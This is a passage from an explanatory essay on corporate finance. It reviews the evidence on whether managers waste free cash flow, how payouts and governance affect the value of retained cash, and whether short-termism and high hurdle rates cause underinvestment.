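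In *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, economists at the Federal Reserve disputed even this. They argued that few of Lamont's companies behaved as if they were short of cash and that most had plenty, and concluded that oil cash flow hadn't significantly affected investment in the non-oil units. Jensen's theory doesn't require a shortage, because the managers it describes spend money when they have it. But managers who like to spend and still have plenty of cash after oil cash flow falls have no obvious reason to cut back, so the criticism also makes Lamont's result harder to use as evidence for Jensen's theory.

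### Cash from lawsuits

Blanchard and colleagues came closest to a clean experiment by looking for companies that had won a lot of money in lawsuits over matters that no longer affected their business. If a company receives $10 million because a competitor treated it unfairly ten years ago, in a market it has since left, it has more cash but the same projects as before.

"What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?" starts with 110 companies that won or lost legal awards, according to newspaper indexes for 1980 to 1986. It drops 76 of them, for example because the company still made the disputed product, the ruling restrained an active competitor, or the terms were secret. It then keeps only winners with adequate records whose awards were about as large as a normal year's operating income or larger, which leaves eleven companies. Four of them won money from AT&T. Pennzoil won by far the largest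 award, $2.31 billion from Texaco after tax and legal fees. The median award was worth 22% of the company's assets.

None of the eleven had an obvious use for the money. Their median q was 0.52, or 0.35 if investors had already included the whole award in the share price. Managers acting for shareholders should have paid out most of the award or repaid debt. The table shows the median for each use over roughly the next three years, as a share of the award.

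| What the companies did | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Extra investment in plant and equipment | 6% |
| Acquisitions | 101% |
| Extra dividends | 0% |
| Share buybacks | 29% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Additional long-term debt | 15% |

The medians don't add up to 100% because each comes from a different company, and because most of the companies borrowed more instead of repaying debt. Some of the acquisitions and buybacks might have happened without the award. Buybacks, for example, rose by only 15% of the award compared with the years before it.

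DASA, which used to make telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection business, and sold two of its three new businesses within two years. UNC, a uranium company, bought businesses that trained pilots and repaired turbines. Most of the buybacks bought out large outside shareholders instead of offering cash to all shareholders. Berkey Photo paid an above-market price for the 16% stake of its largest shareholder, which had planned to increase its holding to 45%. Howell bought shares from members of the founder's family, while its chief executive, the founder's son, increased his own stake from 30% to 53%.

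Some of the spending made sense. Closing a failing business is expensive, and the awards gave several companies the money to do it. UNC spent the equivalent of about 54% of its award on cleaning up its mining and uranium sites. Jamesbury started building a new plant, and its market value rose by more than the award when the news came out, which suggests it had a good project that it had been unable to pay for.

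Blanchard and colleagues then estimated the companies' losses by comparing each one's market value three years later with what it would have been if the money spent on research, plant and acquisitions had earned 10% a year in an investment of similar risk. The median company was $31 million worse off. This probably overstates the waste. The median award was only $8.9 million, and the median company spent about $24 million on research, acquisitions and plant beyond depreciation, so it couldn't have lost $31 million on those investments alone. The calculation assumes that the rest of the company would have kept its value, but many of these companies were already in decline. They also made a more lenient calculation, which assumes that the shares would have ended up worthless without the investment. On that basis, the median loss was only about $55,000, and five of the eleven companies came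 out ahead.

The evidence on how the companies used the money is more convincing than the estimates of lost value. Managers with poor projects and unexpected cash bought other businesses, borrowed more, paid themselves more and paid off shareholders who might have challenged them. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers mainly wanted their companies to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge. The managers had reason to worry, since the three companies that made no significant acquisitions all merged with another company within three years.

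The sample of eleven companies is very small, and it was bound to include weak ones, because an award is more likely to exceed a company's normal income when that income is low. Four of the eleven were losing money before the award. The study shows what managers with poor prospects do with spare cash, but not how often managers are in that position or what a healthy company would do.

### Acquisitions and unexplained investment

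Acquisitions are easier to study than factories because the buyer's share price reacts within days. In 1999, Jarrad Harford used a statistical model to predict how much cash a company would normally hold, and called a company cash-rich if it held much more than that. He found that cash-rich companies were more likely to try to buy others and tended to lose value when they did, about seven cents for each dollar of excess cash they held. The combined companies' operating performance declined afterwards.

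Harford's model deals with part of the main difficulty, because it allows for some companies needing more cash than others. The bidder's share price is also some evidence of the quality of the purchase, but it can fall for other reasons. If investors had expected the company to pay out its cash, or thought it had better projects of its own, a bid could disappoint them even at a fair price.

Accounting researchers have applied a similar method to all investment. They subtract the spending needed to replace worn-out assets, then use the company's growth prospects, size, past investment and similar information to predict how much it would normally spend on new projects. They count anything above that as over-investment. Suppose a company generates $150 million of cash from its operations and invests $130 million, of which $60 million replaces old equipment and $70 million pays for new projects.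 If the model predicts $50 million of new projects, the company over-invested by $20 million. Its free cash flow is $40 million, which is the $150 million less replacement spending and the predicted $50 million, so half of its free cash flow went to over-investment.

Companies with the most free cash flow over-invest the most by this measure. But if managers invest in a good project that the growth measures don't pick up, the model counts the spending as over-investment. The method also can't measure how much companies waste overall, because the statistical technique sets the average over-investment across all companies to zero. If every company wasted a tenth of its investment, that waste would count as normal investment. The method can only show which companies spend more than others in similar circumstances.

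The evidence on sales growth is similar. *The Free Cash Flow Hypothesis for Sales Growth and Firm Performance* (2000) found that companies with free cash flow gained less from growing their sales than companies without it. This suggests that companies with spare money took on some less profitable business to grow. The main difficulty with the comparison remains, because companies with free cash flow may also be older and face more crowded markets.

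### Managers who build too little

The best-known evidence against empire-building comes from studies of how managers behave when they have stronger or weaker incentives to serve shareholders. Stronger incentives should make empire-builders invest less and shirkers invest more.

Aggarwal and Samwick tested this and found that managers with stronger incentives invested more and their companies performed better. They concluded that managers tend to find investment a burden, and found no support for over-investment driven by private benefits. But the incentives may not have caused the difference. A board may give its managers more shares because the company has excellent prospects, and the company would then invest more and do better whatever the managers wanted. The result also describes the average company, so if most managers are reluctant to invest, it could miss a few in cash-rich companies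 who invest far too much.

In 2003, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used a more convincing source of variation, the laws many American states passed in the 1980s to make hostile takeovers harder. These laws made managers' jobs safer for reasons mostly unrelated to their companies' projects. The protected companies opened fewer new plants, although managers who wanted to build empires should have opened more. They also closed fewer old plants and paid their workers more, especially white-collar workers, and their productivity and profitability fell. These results fit managers who want a quiet life much better than managers who want a bigger company.

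But the laws gave managers more safety and no extra cash, so this evidence doesn't settle what a manager would do with a windfall. Managers who avoid closing an old plant are also keeping shareholders' money in a business that may not earn its cost of capital. Shareholders lose from this as they do from wasteful expansion, but a researcher who looked only for expansion would miss this loss.

Malmendier and Tate's 2005 study found that investment depended more on cash flow under overconfident chief executives than under others, especially in companies that would have had to sell shares without that cash. At least some of the link between cash and investment therefore seems to come from managers who believe in their projects enough to keep their own money in the company, rather than from selfishness.

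In 2010, Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes sent a questionnaire to 992 companies in Western Europe with several lines of business, and 115 finance chiefs completed it (*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, 2022). Of those who answered the question, 56% agreed that their company's division managers tended to build empires, and 56% agreed that these managers lobbied headquarters for money. Only 11% thought that a lack of effort was common.

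Some companies set an inflated hurdle rate, the minimum expected return a project needs for approval, because they expected divisional managers to exaggerate. Some let a division they distrusted spend only the cash it generated. Headquarters made the final decision on major investments at nearly all of the companies, but on average about 40% of capital spending didn't need its explicit approval. The median company let its divisions approve projects of up to half a million euros.

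The finance chiefs were judging their subordinates, and people may notice empire-building more easily in others than in themselves. They weren't asked whether their chief executive had the same tendency. The respondents were also a self-selected 11.6% of the companies contacted. Still, the survey suggests that the desire to expand is common at lower levels, and that head offices know about it and try to limit it.

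### How much do companies waste?

The results least affected by the main difficulty come from the lawsuit study and the study of takeover laws, where something outside the company changed its cash or its managers' position, and from the share-price reactions to oil exploration, where investors judged the spending as soon as they heard about it. The lawsuit and oil results show that managers waste money when they have a lot of cash and poor projects. The takeover study shows that managers who are merely safe in their jobs become reluctant to change anything. These findings are compatible, because a $2 billion windfall and protection from a takeover may tempt managers in different ways. The comparisons of profits with retained earnings are much weaker evidence, since the method of measurement can account for a large part of the gap.

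Losses vary greatly by company. Oil companies seem to have lost 10 to 40 cents or more of each exploration dollar in their worst years, while Harford's cash-rich bidders lost seven cents for each dollar of excess cash. For ordinary American companies, Elkamhi and colleagues estimated a loss of only about 2% of the company's value.

*Corporate Governance and the Returns on Investment* (Gugler, Mueller and Yurtoglu, 2004) covers more than 19,000 companies in 61 countries. Companies in countries with legal systems of English origin earned at least their cost of capital on average, while those in civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe, earned less. In *Corporate Governance and the Determinants of Investment*, the same researchers found that Continental European companies with poor opportunities invested too much and those with good opportunities invested too little, and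 that both problems were worse there than in Anglo-Saxon countries. Investment was most sensitive to cash flow in family-controlled companies, so having an owner in charge doesn't remove the problem.

Companies can waste a lot of money even when their average return is at or above the cost of capital. Suppose the cost of capital is 9%, and young companies earn 12% on new projects while mature companies earn 6%, with each group making half of all investment. The average return is 9%, but the mature companies' owners would have earned more by investing that money elsewhere. Mueller and Yun found that young companies earned more than the cost of capital and mature companies earned less, which suggests that something like this happens in practice. Most of the evidence therefore points to modest losses in the typical company and large ones in a minority of older companies that have far more cash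 than good projects.

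## What do payouts reveal about how shareholders value retained cash?

Share prices and payouts offer another way to judge retained earnings, without estimating what each project earned. If investors trust a company's managers, a dollar in its bank account should add about a dollar to its market value. If they expect the managers to waste some of it, it will add less, and shareholders with enough power to get the cash out will want to do so.

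### Steady dividends

The dividend in any one year is a poor guide to what shareholders think of a company's cash, because dividends change slowly. Lintner's executives started from the existing dividend and asked whether it needed to change, and they avoided increases they might have to reverse. Economists write his rule as:

change in dividend = speed × (target share × profit − last year's dividend)

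In the earlier example, where profit rises from 100 to 140, the company keeps about 47 more than its own target implies before the dividend catches up. Someone who saw only the accounts might take this for hoarding. When profit falls, the same slow adjustment makes the company pay out more than its target.

Companies still tend to keep their dividends steady. Damodaran, a finance professor, found in *Data Update 8 for 2026* that in every year from 1988 to 2025, more American companies left their dividend unchanged than changed it. Almost 18% of the world's loss-making companies paid a dividend in 2025, often from inertia or because their competitors did. Chetty and Saez reported in *Dividend Taxes and Corporate Behavior* (2004) that about 11% of American listed companies started or raised a regular dividend in an average quarter, while fewer than 2% cut one.

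Because managers hate to cut dividends, investors can infer from an increase that managers expect profits to last. Economists call this signalling. The signal is believable because a weak company that copied the increase would soon have to borrow, drop investments or cut the dividend again. On this view, companies pay dividends to convince outsiders of their prospects rather than to keep cash away from managers.

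Signalling may explain why dividends are steady, but it is a poor explanation of which companies pay them. Young, little-known companies most need to convince outsiders, yet they rarely pay dividends. According to Chetty and Saez, 20 companies paid more than half of all dividends from listed American companies, and investors already knew a great deal about companies of that size.

### Who pays and who keeps

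Payouts usually depend on a company's age. A start-up loses money and has to raise more, and a young growing company reinvests whatever it earns. A mature company earns more than it can usefully spend, so it pays out the rest. A loyal manager would follow this pattern, and shareholders would also demand it from a disloyal one.

*Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz, 2004) estimates how much cash mature companies would have held if they had paid no dividends. It covers the 25 American industrial companies that had paid the most in dividends since 1950 and were still paying in 2002. Without those dividends, they would have held $1.8 trillion in cash in 2002, instead of about $160 billion. Cash at the median company would have been 51% of assets instead of 6%. The companies could have repaid all their long-term debt and still had about $1 trillion more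 cash than they actually held.

The calculation adds the dividends paid from 1950 to 2002, which total $1.6 trillion after inflation, to the companies' actual cash. The estimate is too low, partly because it assumes that the dividends, if retained, would have earned nothing after tax and inflation. At a real return of 1% a year, the $1.6 trillion would have become $2 trillion. The estimate also leaves out dividends from before 1950, of which General Motors alone paid $48.5 billion, and dividends paid by companies that the 25 later bought.

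The other assumption, that nothing else would have changed, is much less realistic. Managers with an extra $1.6 trillion would have spent some of it rather than leave it all in the bank for fifty years. Shareholders would have rebelled or someone would have tried to buy the companies for their cash, and the tax authorities would have noticed too. The figure therefore shows how much money shareholders would have had to trust managers with, not how much cash the companies would have held. DeAngelo and colleagues argue that it far exceeds any reasonable estimate of what the companies' good projects needed.

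They then calculated the share of each company's equity that came from retained earnings, rather than from money investors put in, and tested whether companies with a higher share were more likely to pay dividends. Suppose a biotech company and an old food company each hold $100 million in cash. The biotech company has just raised it by selling shares to build a laboratory, and the food company has saved it from past profits. Only the food company is likely to have cash it has no use for. For a company of median size on the New York Stock Exchange, the chance of paying a dividend rises from about 50% when a tenth of its equity comes from retained earnings to more than 80% when nine tenths does. Current profit and growth matter much less.

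The result fits Jensen's theory, but it also fits companies that run out of good projects and pay out the money without any pressure. The published version of the paper, from 2006, presents the finding as a test of the life-cycle theory and drops agency costs from its title. The evidence does count against a crude version of Jensen's argument, in which managers keep whatever they can, because the managers of these 25 companies gave up $1.6 trillion over half a century.

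### The price of a dollar inside a company

Suppose a company has $1 billion in spare cash. If investors expect it to pay out half the cash and spend the other half on projects worth 60 cents per dollar spent, the cash adds only $800 million to the company's value. A researcher who could compare the company with an identical one without spare cash would find that investors value each dollar of the cash at 80 cents.

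Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007), in *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings*, estimated American companies' excess cash in much the same way as Harford had, then compared companies whose managers were easy to challenge with companies whose managers were well protected. They measured how protected managers were in several ways, including the number of takeover defences a company had and the share owned by large institutional investors. Investors valued a dollar of cash in a badly governed company at only 42 to 88 cents, and good governance roughly doubled that value.

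In their 2005 draft, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith also found that badly governed companies used up their excess cash faster and put it into assets with low accounting returns. Performance did not decline at well-governed companies that spent their excess cash.

The size of a company's cash pile is a poor measure of managerial waste, because managers can waste money either by spending it or by holding it. Harford, Mansi and Maxwell, in *Corporate Governance and Firm Cash Holdings*, found that American companies with weak shareholder rights hold less cash than others because they spend it, mostly on acquisitions. But Dittmar, Mahrt-Smith and Servaes (2002), in *Corporate Liquidity*, studied more than 11,000 companies in 45 countries and found that those in countries with weak shareholder rights held up to twice as much cash as those in countries with strong ones. Whether managers spend the cash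 or hold it may depend on whether anyone would punish them for holding it.

A comparison of countries also supports the idea that investors discount cash they can't protect. Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson (2006), in *Does the Contribution of Corporate Cash Holdings and Dividends to Firm Value Depend on Governance?*, found that cash adds much less to a company's value, and dividends add more, in countries where the law protects investors poorly. If a controlling family can easily divert cash kept in the company, small shareholders have good reason to pay extra for cash that is paid out to them.

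The American figures are less reliable than they look. Halford, McConnell and colleagues (2020), in *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash*, examined a popular method of measuring how much a company's share price moves when its cash changes, which Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith used for some of their estimates. They reasoned that a company able to raise money by selling shares pays 6% to 8% to do so. A dollar already in the bank therefore saves it at most about nine cents, and should be worth at most about $1.09.

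The estimates go well beyond that limit.

| Companies | Estimated value of one more dollar of cash |
|---|---|
| Well governed, in Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith | $1.27 or $1.62, depending on the measure of governance |
| Average company, in years when its cash rose | $1.07 |
| Average company, in years when its cash fell | $0.15 |
| Companies with very small changes in cash | $3.15 to $3.33 |

An estimate of $1.62 would mean that ordinary, well-run American companies were turning down projects with a risk-adjusted return of up to 62% because they couldn't get the money. A dollar should also be worth the same whether a company has just gained it or is about to spend it, but the estimates for rising and falling cash differ by a factor of seven. Halford and colleagues think this is probably because a change in cash comes with other news about the company. A company whose cash has jumped has often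 had a good year, and the method attributes the resulting rise in its share price to the cash.

They also argue that ignoring the exact figures and looking only at which companies score higher doesn't fix the method. A rise from 60 to 70 cents would suggest that companies were wasting less money, but a rise from $1.20 to $1.30 would suggest that they were finding it harder to raise funds. This seriously weakens the claim that good governance doubles the value of cash. It does less to weaken the finding that badly governed companies put their excess cash into low-return assets, because that finding doesn't depend on the share price. That finding and the comparison of countries make it likely that investors discount cash held by managers they can't remove, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

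### Where shareholders have more power

Dividends could depend on shareholders' legal rights in two opposite ways. Shareholders with strong rights might use them to force managers to pay out cash, so dividends would be higher in countries where directors are easy to replace or sue. Or companies might pay dividends to make up for weak rights. A controlling owner who wants to sell more shares in a few years has to show buyers that he won't rob them, and he can do that by paying regular dividends. He needs this reputation most where the courts offer little protection, so dividends would be higher in countries with weak rights.

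In *Agency Problems and Dividend Policies Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (1998) compared 4,000 companies in 33 countries to test two models of dividends, the outcome model and the substitute model. Companies paid out more where minority shareholders had stronger rights, which supports the outcome model.

The outcome model also predicts how payouts vary with growth, which helps to distinguish it from the explanation that shareholders simply like dividends. Shareholders who can count on getting cash later have no need to demand it from a company with excellent projects. Those with few rights will take whatever they can get, even if the company could have invested it well. In countries with strong rights, fast-growing companies should therefore pay out noticeably less than slow-growing ones, and the results show this pattern. Strong rights thus seem to let shareholders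 leave cash in companies with good projects and get it back from the others.

But countries differ in more than their laws. Fidrmuc and Jacob (2008), in *A Cultural Explanation for the Agency Model of Dividends*, studied 6,982 companies in 41 countries and found that culture explained payouts better than the origin of a country's legal system did. Payouts were higher in countries that valued individualism, accepted less inequality of power and were more comfortable with uncertainty. Thirty or forty countries are too few to separate the effects of laws from those of attitudes that developed alongside them. The outcome model is therefore plausible, but comparing countries can't prove it.

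### The American tax cut of 2003

Managers who pay low dividends may be serving their shareholders, because retaining cash can reduce the shareholders' taxes. In 2002, the United States taxed individuals' dividends as ordinary income, at rates of up to 38.6%, so a top-rate taxpayer kept about 61 cents of each dollar paid out. If the company retained the dollar, she paid tax only when she sold her shares, and at a lower rate.

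In May 2003, a new law cut the top tax rate on dividends to 15%, the same as the rate on capital gains. President Bush had proposed the change that January, with almost no earlier discussion, and it applied to all of 2003, so companies had little time to prepare. It made dividends more attractive without changing companies' investment projects.

Regular dividends rose by about 20%, or $5 billion a quarter, according to Chetty and Saez. The share of listed companies paying them had fallen for more than two decades, but it rose from 20% at the end of 2002 to almost 25% by mid-2004. To check whether the tax cut was the cause, Chetty and Saez looked at American companies whose largest shareholder, such as a pension fund, paid no tax, and at companies in Canada. Companies in neither group became more likely to start paying dividends.

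The companies that responded to the tax cut had top executives who owned a lot of shares and few stock options, or they had a large taxable investor or an independent director with a big stake. An executive with $50 million of shares that pay a 2% dividend receives $1 million a year, and the tax cut raised what he kept from $614,000 to $850,000. An executive with options is worse off when the company pays a dividend. An option to buy a share at $40 is worth $10 if he uses it when the share trades at $50. A $2 dividend lowers the share price to about $48 and the value of the option to about $8, and he doesn't receive the $2.

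Brown, Liang and Weisbenner, in *Executive Financial Incentives and Payout Policy*, also found that executives who owned more stock were more likely to raise dividends after the tax cut. They found no such link in earlier years, when dividends were taxed more heavily. If executives had previously held back cash purely for their shareholders' sake, their own holdings should have made little difference. This suggests that executives responded at least partly to their own tax bills. Chetty and Saez add that this needn't have hurt shareholders, because boards may have given executives shares to align their interests with shareholders' interests.

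Companies with modest expected growth raised their payouts, while fast-growing companies did not. Free-cash-flow theory would predict this if slow-growing companies had no good use for their cash. But the extra dividends may have replaced buybacks, in which case shareholders received the same money in a different form. Brown and colleagues found that companies that started paying dividends in 2003 were more likely than before to reduce their buybacks. Chetty and Saez found that total payouts still rose at companies that started paying dividends. Both can be right if companies cut their buybacks by less than they added in dividends.

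If the cash had been going into bad projects, investment should have fallen at the companies that paid out more after the 2003 dividend tax cut. Supporters of the cut hoped investment would rise, because a lower dividend tax makes it cheaper to raise money from new shareholders. Investment did rise after 2003, but the Roosevelt Institute pointed out, in *The 2003 Dividend Tax Cut Did Nothing to Help the Real Economy*, that it would probably have risen anyway as the economy left a recession. Yagan (2015), in *Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy*, therefore used tax returns from 1996 to 2008 to compare investment at ordinary companies and at S corporations, whose owners pay income tax on the profits directly and so pay no separate dividend tax.

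Yagan found that the tax cut had no effect on investment or employees' pay. The upper limit of the estimate in an earlier version of the paper implied that a tax cut of this size could have raised investment by at most about 3%.

Companies paid out cash without investing any less, but this doesn't prove that the cash had been idle. Some companies may have dropped bad projects while others started good ones, leaving average investment unchanged, or companies may have borrowed the money. The law also limits how many shareholders an S corporation can have, so Yagan's comparison is most informative about companies far smaller than Microsoft, which started paying dividends in 2003 and announced a $32 billion special dividend the next year. His result shows that a large tax cut didn't change investment at ordinary companies, but not what the biggest holders of cash would otherwise have done with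 it.

### Payouts since 2000

American companies now pay out far more than they did when Jensen wrote. Kahle and Stulz (2020), in *Why Are Corporate Payouts So High in the 2000s?*, found that the average yearly payout of industrial companies, after inflation, was more than three times as large in 2000–2019 as in 1971–1999. Higher profits account for 37% of the increase, and the other 63% came from companies paying out a larger share of their profits.

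The companies were older and larger and had more free cash flow, but they also paid out a larger share of it, as we would expect if shareholders had become better at getting cash out of managers. Capital spending fell, but Kahle and Stulz found that it fell by about as much at companies that paid nothing. This makes payouts an unlikely cause, although critics of buybacks think managers cut investment to pay for them.

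A growing share of payouts comes through buybacks. In 2025, American companies bought back $1.153 trillion of their own shares, close to 60% of the cash they returned, and fewer than 30% of those companies paid a dividend. Damodaran thinks the main attraction is that a company can stop buying back shares without breaking a promise, as many did in 2008 and 2020. Under free-cash-flow theory, that flexibility is a drawback, because managers who can stop whenever they like keep control of next year's cash.

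DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner (2025), in *Agency cost of free cash flow, capital allocation, and payouts*, emphasise that mature companies that return cash make up most of the stock market by either value or earnings. Large total payouts therefore mostly reflect what old, profitable companies do. Damodaran argues that the cash then moves from these companies to younger ones that need it. His data show that older companies pay out more relative to their market value, which fits his argument, but the data can't show where shareholders then put the money.

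Much of what companies pay shareholders is newly raised money rather than spare cash. In *Financing Payouts*, Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz (2025) studied 11,557 American companies from 1989 to 2019. In an average year, 43% of the companies that paid out cash also raised new money, almost always by borrowing. They raised 31 cents for every dollar that listed companies paid out. Steady dividends don't explain this, because most of the borrowed money paid for buybacks and the gap between payouts and free cash flow was just as large over five-year periods. Nearly two thirds of the companies that raised money for payouts did so at least every second year.

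Easterbrook suggested that companies pay out and raise money together so that investors keep checking on managers. Farre-Mensa and colleagues found a more mundane reason, that companies want to keep their debt from shrinking relative to their assets. A company with $1,000 million of assets and $300 million of debt might earn $100 million and invest all of it. Its debt would then fall from 30% to 27% of its assets. If it borrowed $30 million and bought back $30 million of shares, the ratio would return to 30%. If it kept the borrowed money in the bank instead, its assets would grow too, and it would have to borrow about $43 million to reach 30%.

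Companies want the debt partly because the interest is tax-deductible. When American states raised their corporate taxes, companies there borrowed more to buy back shares. Until the end of 2017, multinationals could also put off American tax on foreign profits by leaving them abroad, and many borrowed at home to pay their shareholders. After the law changed, the companies with the most to gain from this no longer borrowed more for payouts than others did.

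Damodaran disputes that debt pays for buybacks, noting that companies that bought back shares in 2025 had much less debt than those that didn't. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. His measure of the cash available to shareholders includes newly borrowed money, so a buyback funded entirely by a new loan would count as funded by free cash flow. His comparison of debt levels is also compatible with the other findings, because the typical company that borrowed for a buyback started with less debt than its target.

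Total American payouts overstate how much cash managers have given up. A company that borrows $30 million and pays it out has as much to spend as before, although it now owes interest. The companies that worried Jensen, those with plenty of cash and poor prospects, mostly use their own money for payouts, while companies with moderate growth do more of the borrowing. Investors seem to notice the difference. Share prices rise on average when a company announces a higher payout, but they rise less when the company has a history of borrowing to fund payouts.

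## Are managers too impatient rather than too patient?

Many executives, investors and politicians complain instead that managers of listed companies invest too little, giving up worthwhile long-run spending to improve the next set of results. Economists call this short-termism or myopia. If the complaint is right, a manager who keeps more cash and ignores the share price may benefit shareholders.

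Jensen thought that managers were myopic when they owned little stock and their pay rewarded accounting profit, or when they misunderstood what moves share prices. He did not blame the stock market, because investors can value a project that pays off in ten years, so the share price should fall when a manager cancels a good one. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who understand share prices and care about them can also behave myopically, even when investors see through it.

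### Why managers pull profit forward

In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, and nobody can see them separately. Investors therefore treat a good year as partly a sign of more good years. Managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after customers. Investors can't see how much they do this. With a cost of capital of 9%, the first dollar pulled forward costs $1.09 next year. Each further dollar costs more, because managers give up their least profitable investments first.

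Suppose a company would earn $100 million a year if its managers never pulled earnings forward. Instead they pull $10 million forward every year, which costs the company $11.5 million the year after, so they report $98.5 million. Investors know about the habit, add back the $1.5 million and value the company correctly.

If the managers stop for a year, they still have to absorb the $11.5 million from the year before, so they report $88.5 million. Investors don't know that they have stopped, so they add back the usual $1.5 million and conclude that the business earned only $90 million. If investors treat half of the $10 million shortfall as permanent, they cut their forecast by $5 million a year. The company's market value then falls by about $56 million, even though stopping has made the company about half a million dollars more valuable.

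All of them would be better off if nobody pulled profit forward, but as long as investors expect it, each manager has a reason to do it. How far he goes depends on how much he cares about today's share price. Stein assumes that the manager sells a fraction π of his shares at today's price, or expects to lose them to a takeover bidder with probability π. The lowest return he will then accept on a new investment is:

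lowest acceptable return = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πa ÷ r) − 1

Here r is the cost of capital and a is the share of a surprise in earnings that investors expect to last. If π is zero, the manager accepts anything that earns the cost of capital. If r is 9% and a is one half, he rejects any investment that returns less than about 16% when π is 1%, and less than about 24% when π is 2%. A small π matters so much because investors will pay about $11 for an extra dollar that they expect every year.

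These figures apply only to spending that investors can't tell apart from ordinary costs. Anyone can see a new factory, and accounts show research spending separately, so Stein expected managers to cut less visible investments, such as low prices meant to win loyal customers. He expected the problem to be smaller at start-ups, because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future.

Industrial companies' shares rose on news of more capital spending, and Jensen inferred from this that managers had no reason to hold back. Stein replied that the more managers underinvest, the more the shares should rise on such news. If managers approve only projects that return 16% or more, an approved project is better news than one from a company that accepts returns of 9%.

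He illustrated the theory with the chip maker Analog Devices, which financed young technology companies through a subsidiary. Until the accounting rules changed in 1985, those companies' losses did not appear in Analog's own earnings. The subsidiary's investment fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, although the new rules had not made the young companies any less promising. But Analog's spending on in-house research, which also reduced its earnings, kept growing briskly, so the case gives the theory only modest support.

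### What finance chiefs say they would do

Some cuts are hard to detect in company accounts, so researchers have asked the people who make them. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at 401 companies and interviewed 20 more. To avoid missing an earnings target, 80% said their company would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% would delay a new project even at a small loss of value, and 78% would give up some value to make earnings smoother.

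One question described a project that would return 16% at a company with a 12% cost of capital. The project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average stated chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
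| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The fall from 80% to 59% is what we would expect if managers reject good projects to hit a target. The last row is harder to explain, because a company heading for $1.40 will miss the target anyway and should have little to lose by taking the project. Graham and colleagues had expected more managers to accept it. Some of the reluctance must come from something other than the target, perhaps a dislike of reporting even worse results.

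Stock market pressure doesn't easily explain the answers from the 46 private companies, which have no public share price to protect. Eighty-six percent of their executives would cut discretionary spending, and their average chance of taking the project fell from 79% to 63% when it meant missing the target. Many private companies do have lenders to satisfy, however.

Surveyed executives cited the share price and their own reputations much more often than bonuses as reasons for trying to meet earnings targets. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) claimed that companies lose more value by chasing these targets than investors had lost in recent high-profile frauds. The survey is better evidence that the practice is common than of how much value it destroys, because executives mostly described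 small or moderate sacrifices and only about one in ten of those contacted replied.

A later survey by McKinsey (2014), which a large Canadian pension investor helped commission, found that 79% of executives and directors felt the most pressure to deliver results within two years. 73% thought their company should plan at least three years ahead, but only just over half said their management team did. One reason may be that managers can't forecast that far ahead. Graham (2022) reported in *Presidential Address* that finance chiefs consider their companies' forecasts reliable only two years ahead.

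### Listed companies and private ones

If the stock market makes managers short-sighted, private companies should invest better than listed ones. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries, using more than 400,000 yearly observations from 2001 to 2011. The private companies invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to changes in opportunities, even though listed companies can raise money more cheaply.

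Managers who want a quiet life would also respond sluggishly to opportunities, so Asker and colleagues looked for a pattern that only short-termism should produce. They used differences in how strongly share prices react to earnings news. Where prices did not react, listed and private companies responded to opportunities equally well. The stronger the reaction, the less listed companies responded, while private companies' behaviour stayed the same.

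The best evidence that market pressure distorts investment is that private companies invest more than listed ones and respond more to new opportunities, but this relies on private companies being the right standard. Most of them are run by an owner, and investment at family-controlled companies can follow cash flow very closely, so some of their extra spending could be waste. Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard found the opposite pattern in a 2016 study of American natural gas producers, where private producers' drilling responded about 60% less to changes in the price of gas than listed producers' did. The price of gas is a cleaner measure of opportunity than most researchers have, but the study covers a single industry that needs a lot of capital, which may favour listed companies.

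### Hurdle rates

Poterba and Summers surveyed the chief executives of the Fortune 1,000 in 1990 for *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (1995), and 228 answered. The average hurdle rate, the return a company requires from an investment, was 12.2% after inflation. American shares had returned about 7% a year after inflation since the 1920s, and corporate bonds less than 2%. Hurdle rates had no clear relationship to how risky the companies were.

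A high hurdle rate penalises distant payoffs the most. Raising the rate from 9% to 12% reduces the present value of a dollar due in five years by 13%, and of a dollar due in thirty years by 56%. Companies that set high hurdle rates will tend to choose short projects, whether or not their managers intend to be impatient.

Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, built a much larger record from calls that companies held with investors between 2002 and 2021. With a team of assistants, they read 74,000 paragraphs and recorded the required returns and estimated costs of capital that managers at roughly 2,500 companies had mentioned. When a company's estimate of its cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its required return rose by only about a quarter of a point over three to four years. As the cost of capital fell, the average gap between required returns and the cost of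 capital in the United States therefore widened by about 2.5 points. When a company's gap was one point wider, its investment rate was 0.8 points lower over the next year. Gormsen and Huber estimate that the wider gaps could explain most of the shortfall in American investment since 2002 relative to what high share prices would predict.

Part of the gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital comes from overheads rather than impatience. Many companies leave head-office costs out of their project forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to make up for them. If those costs reduce a project's annual return by three percentage points, a project forecast to earn 12% earns 9%. Gormsen and Huber found a much smaller gap among companies that counted all their overheads, though it did not disappear.

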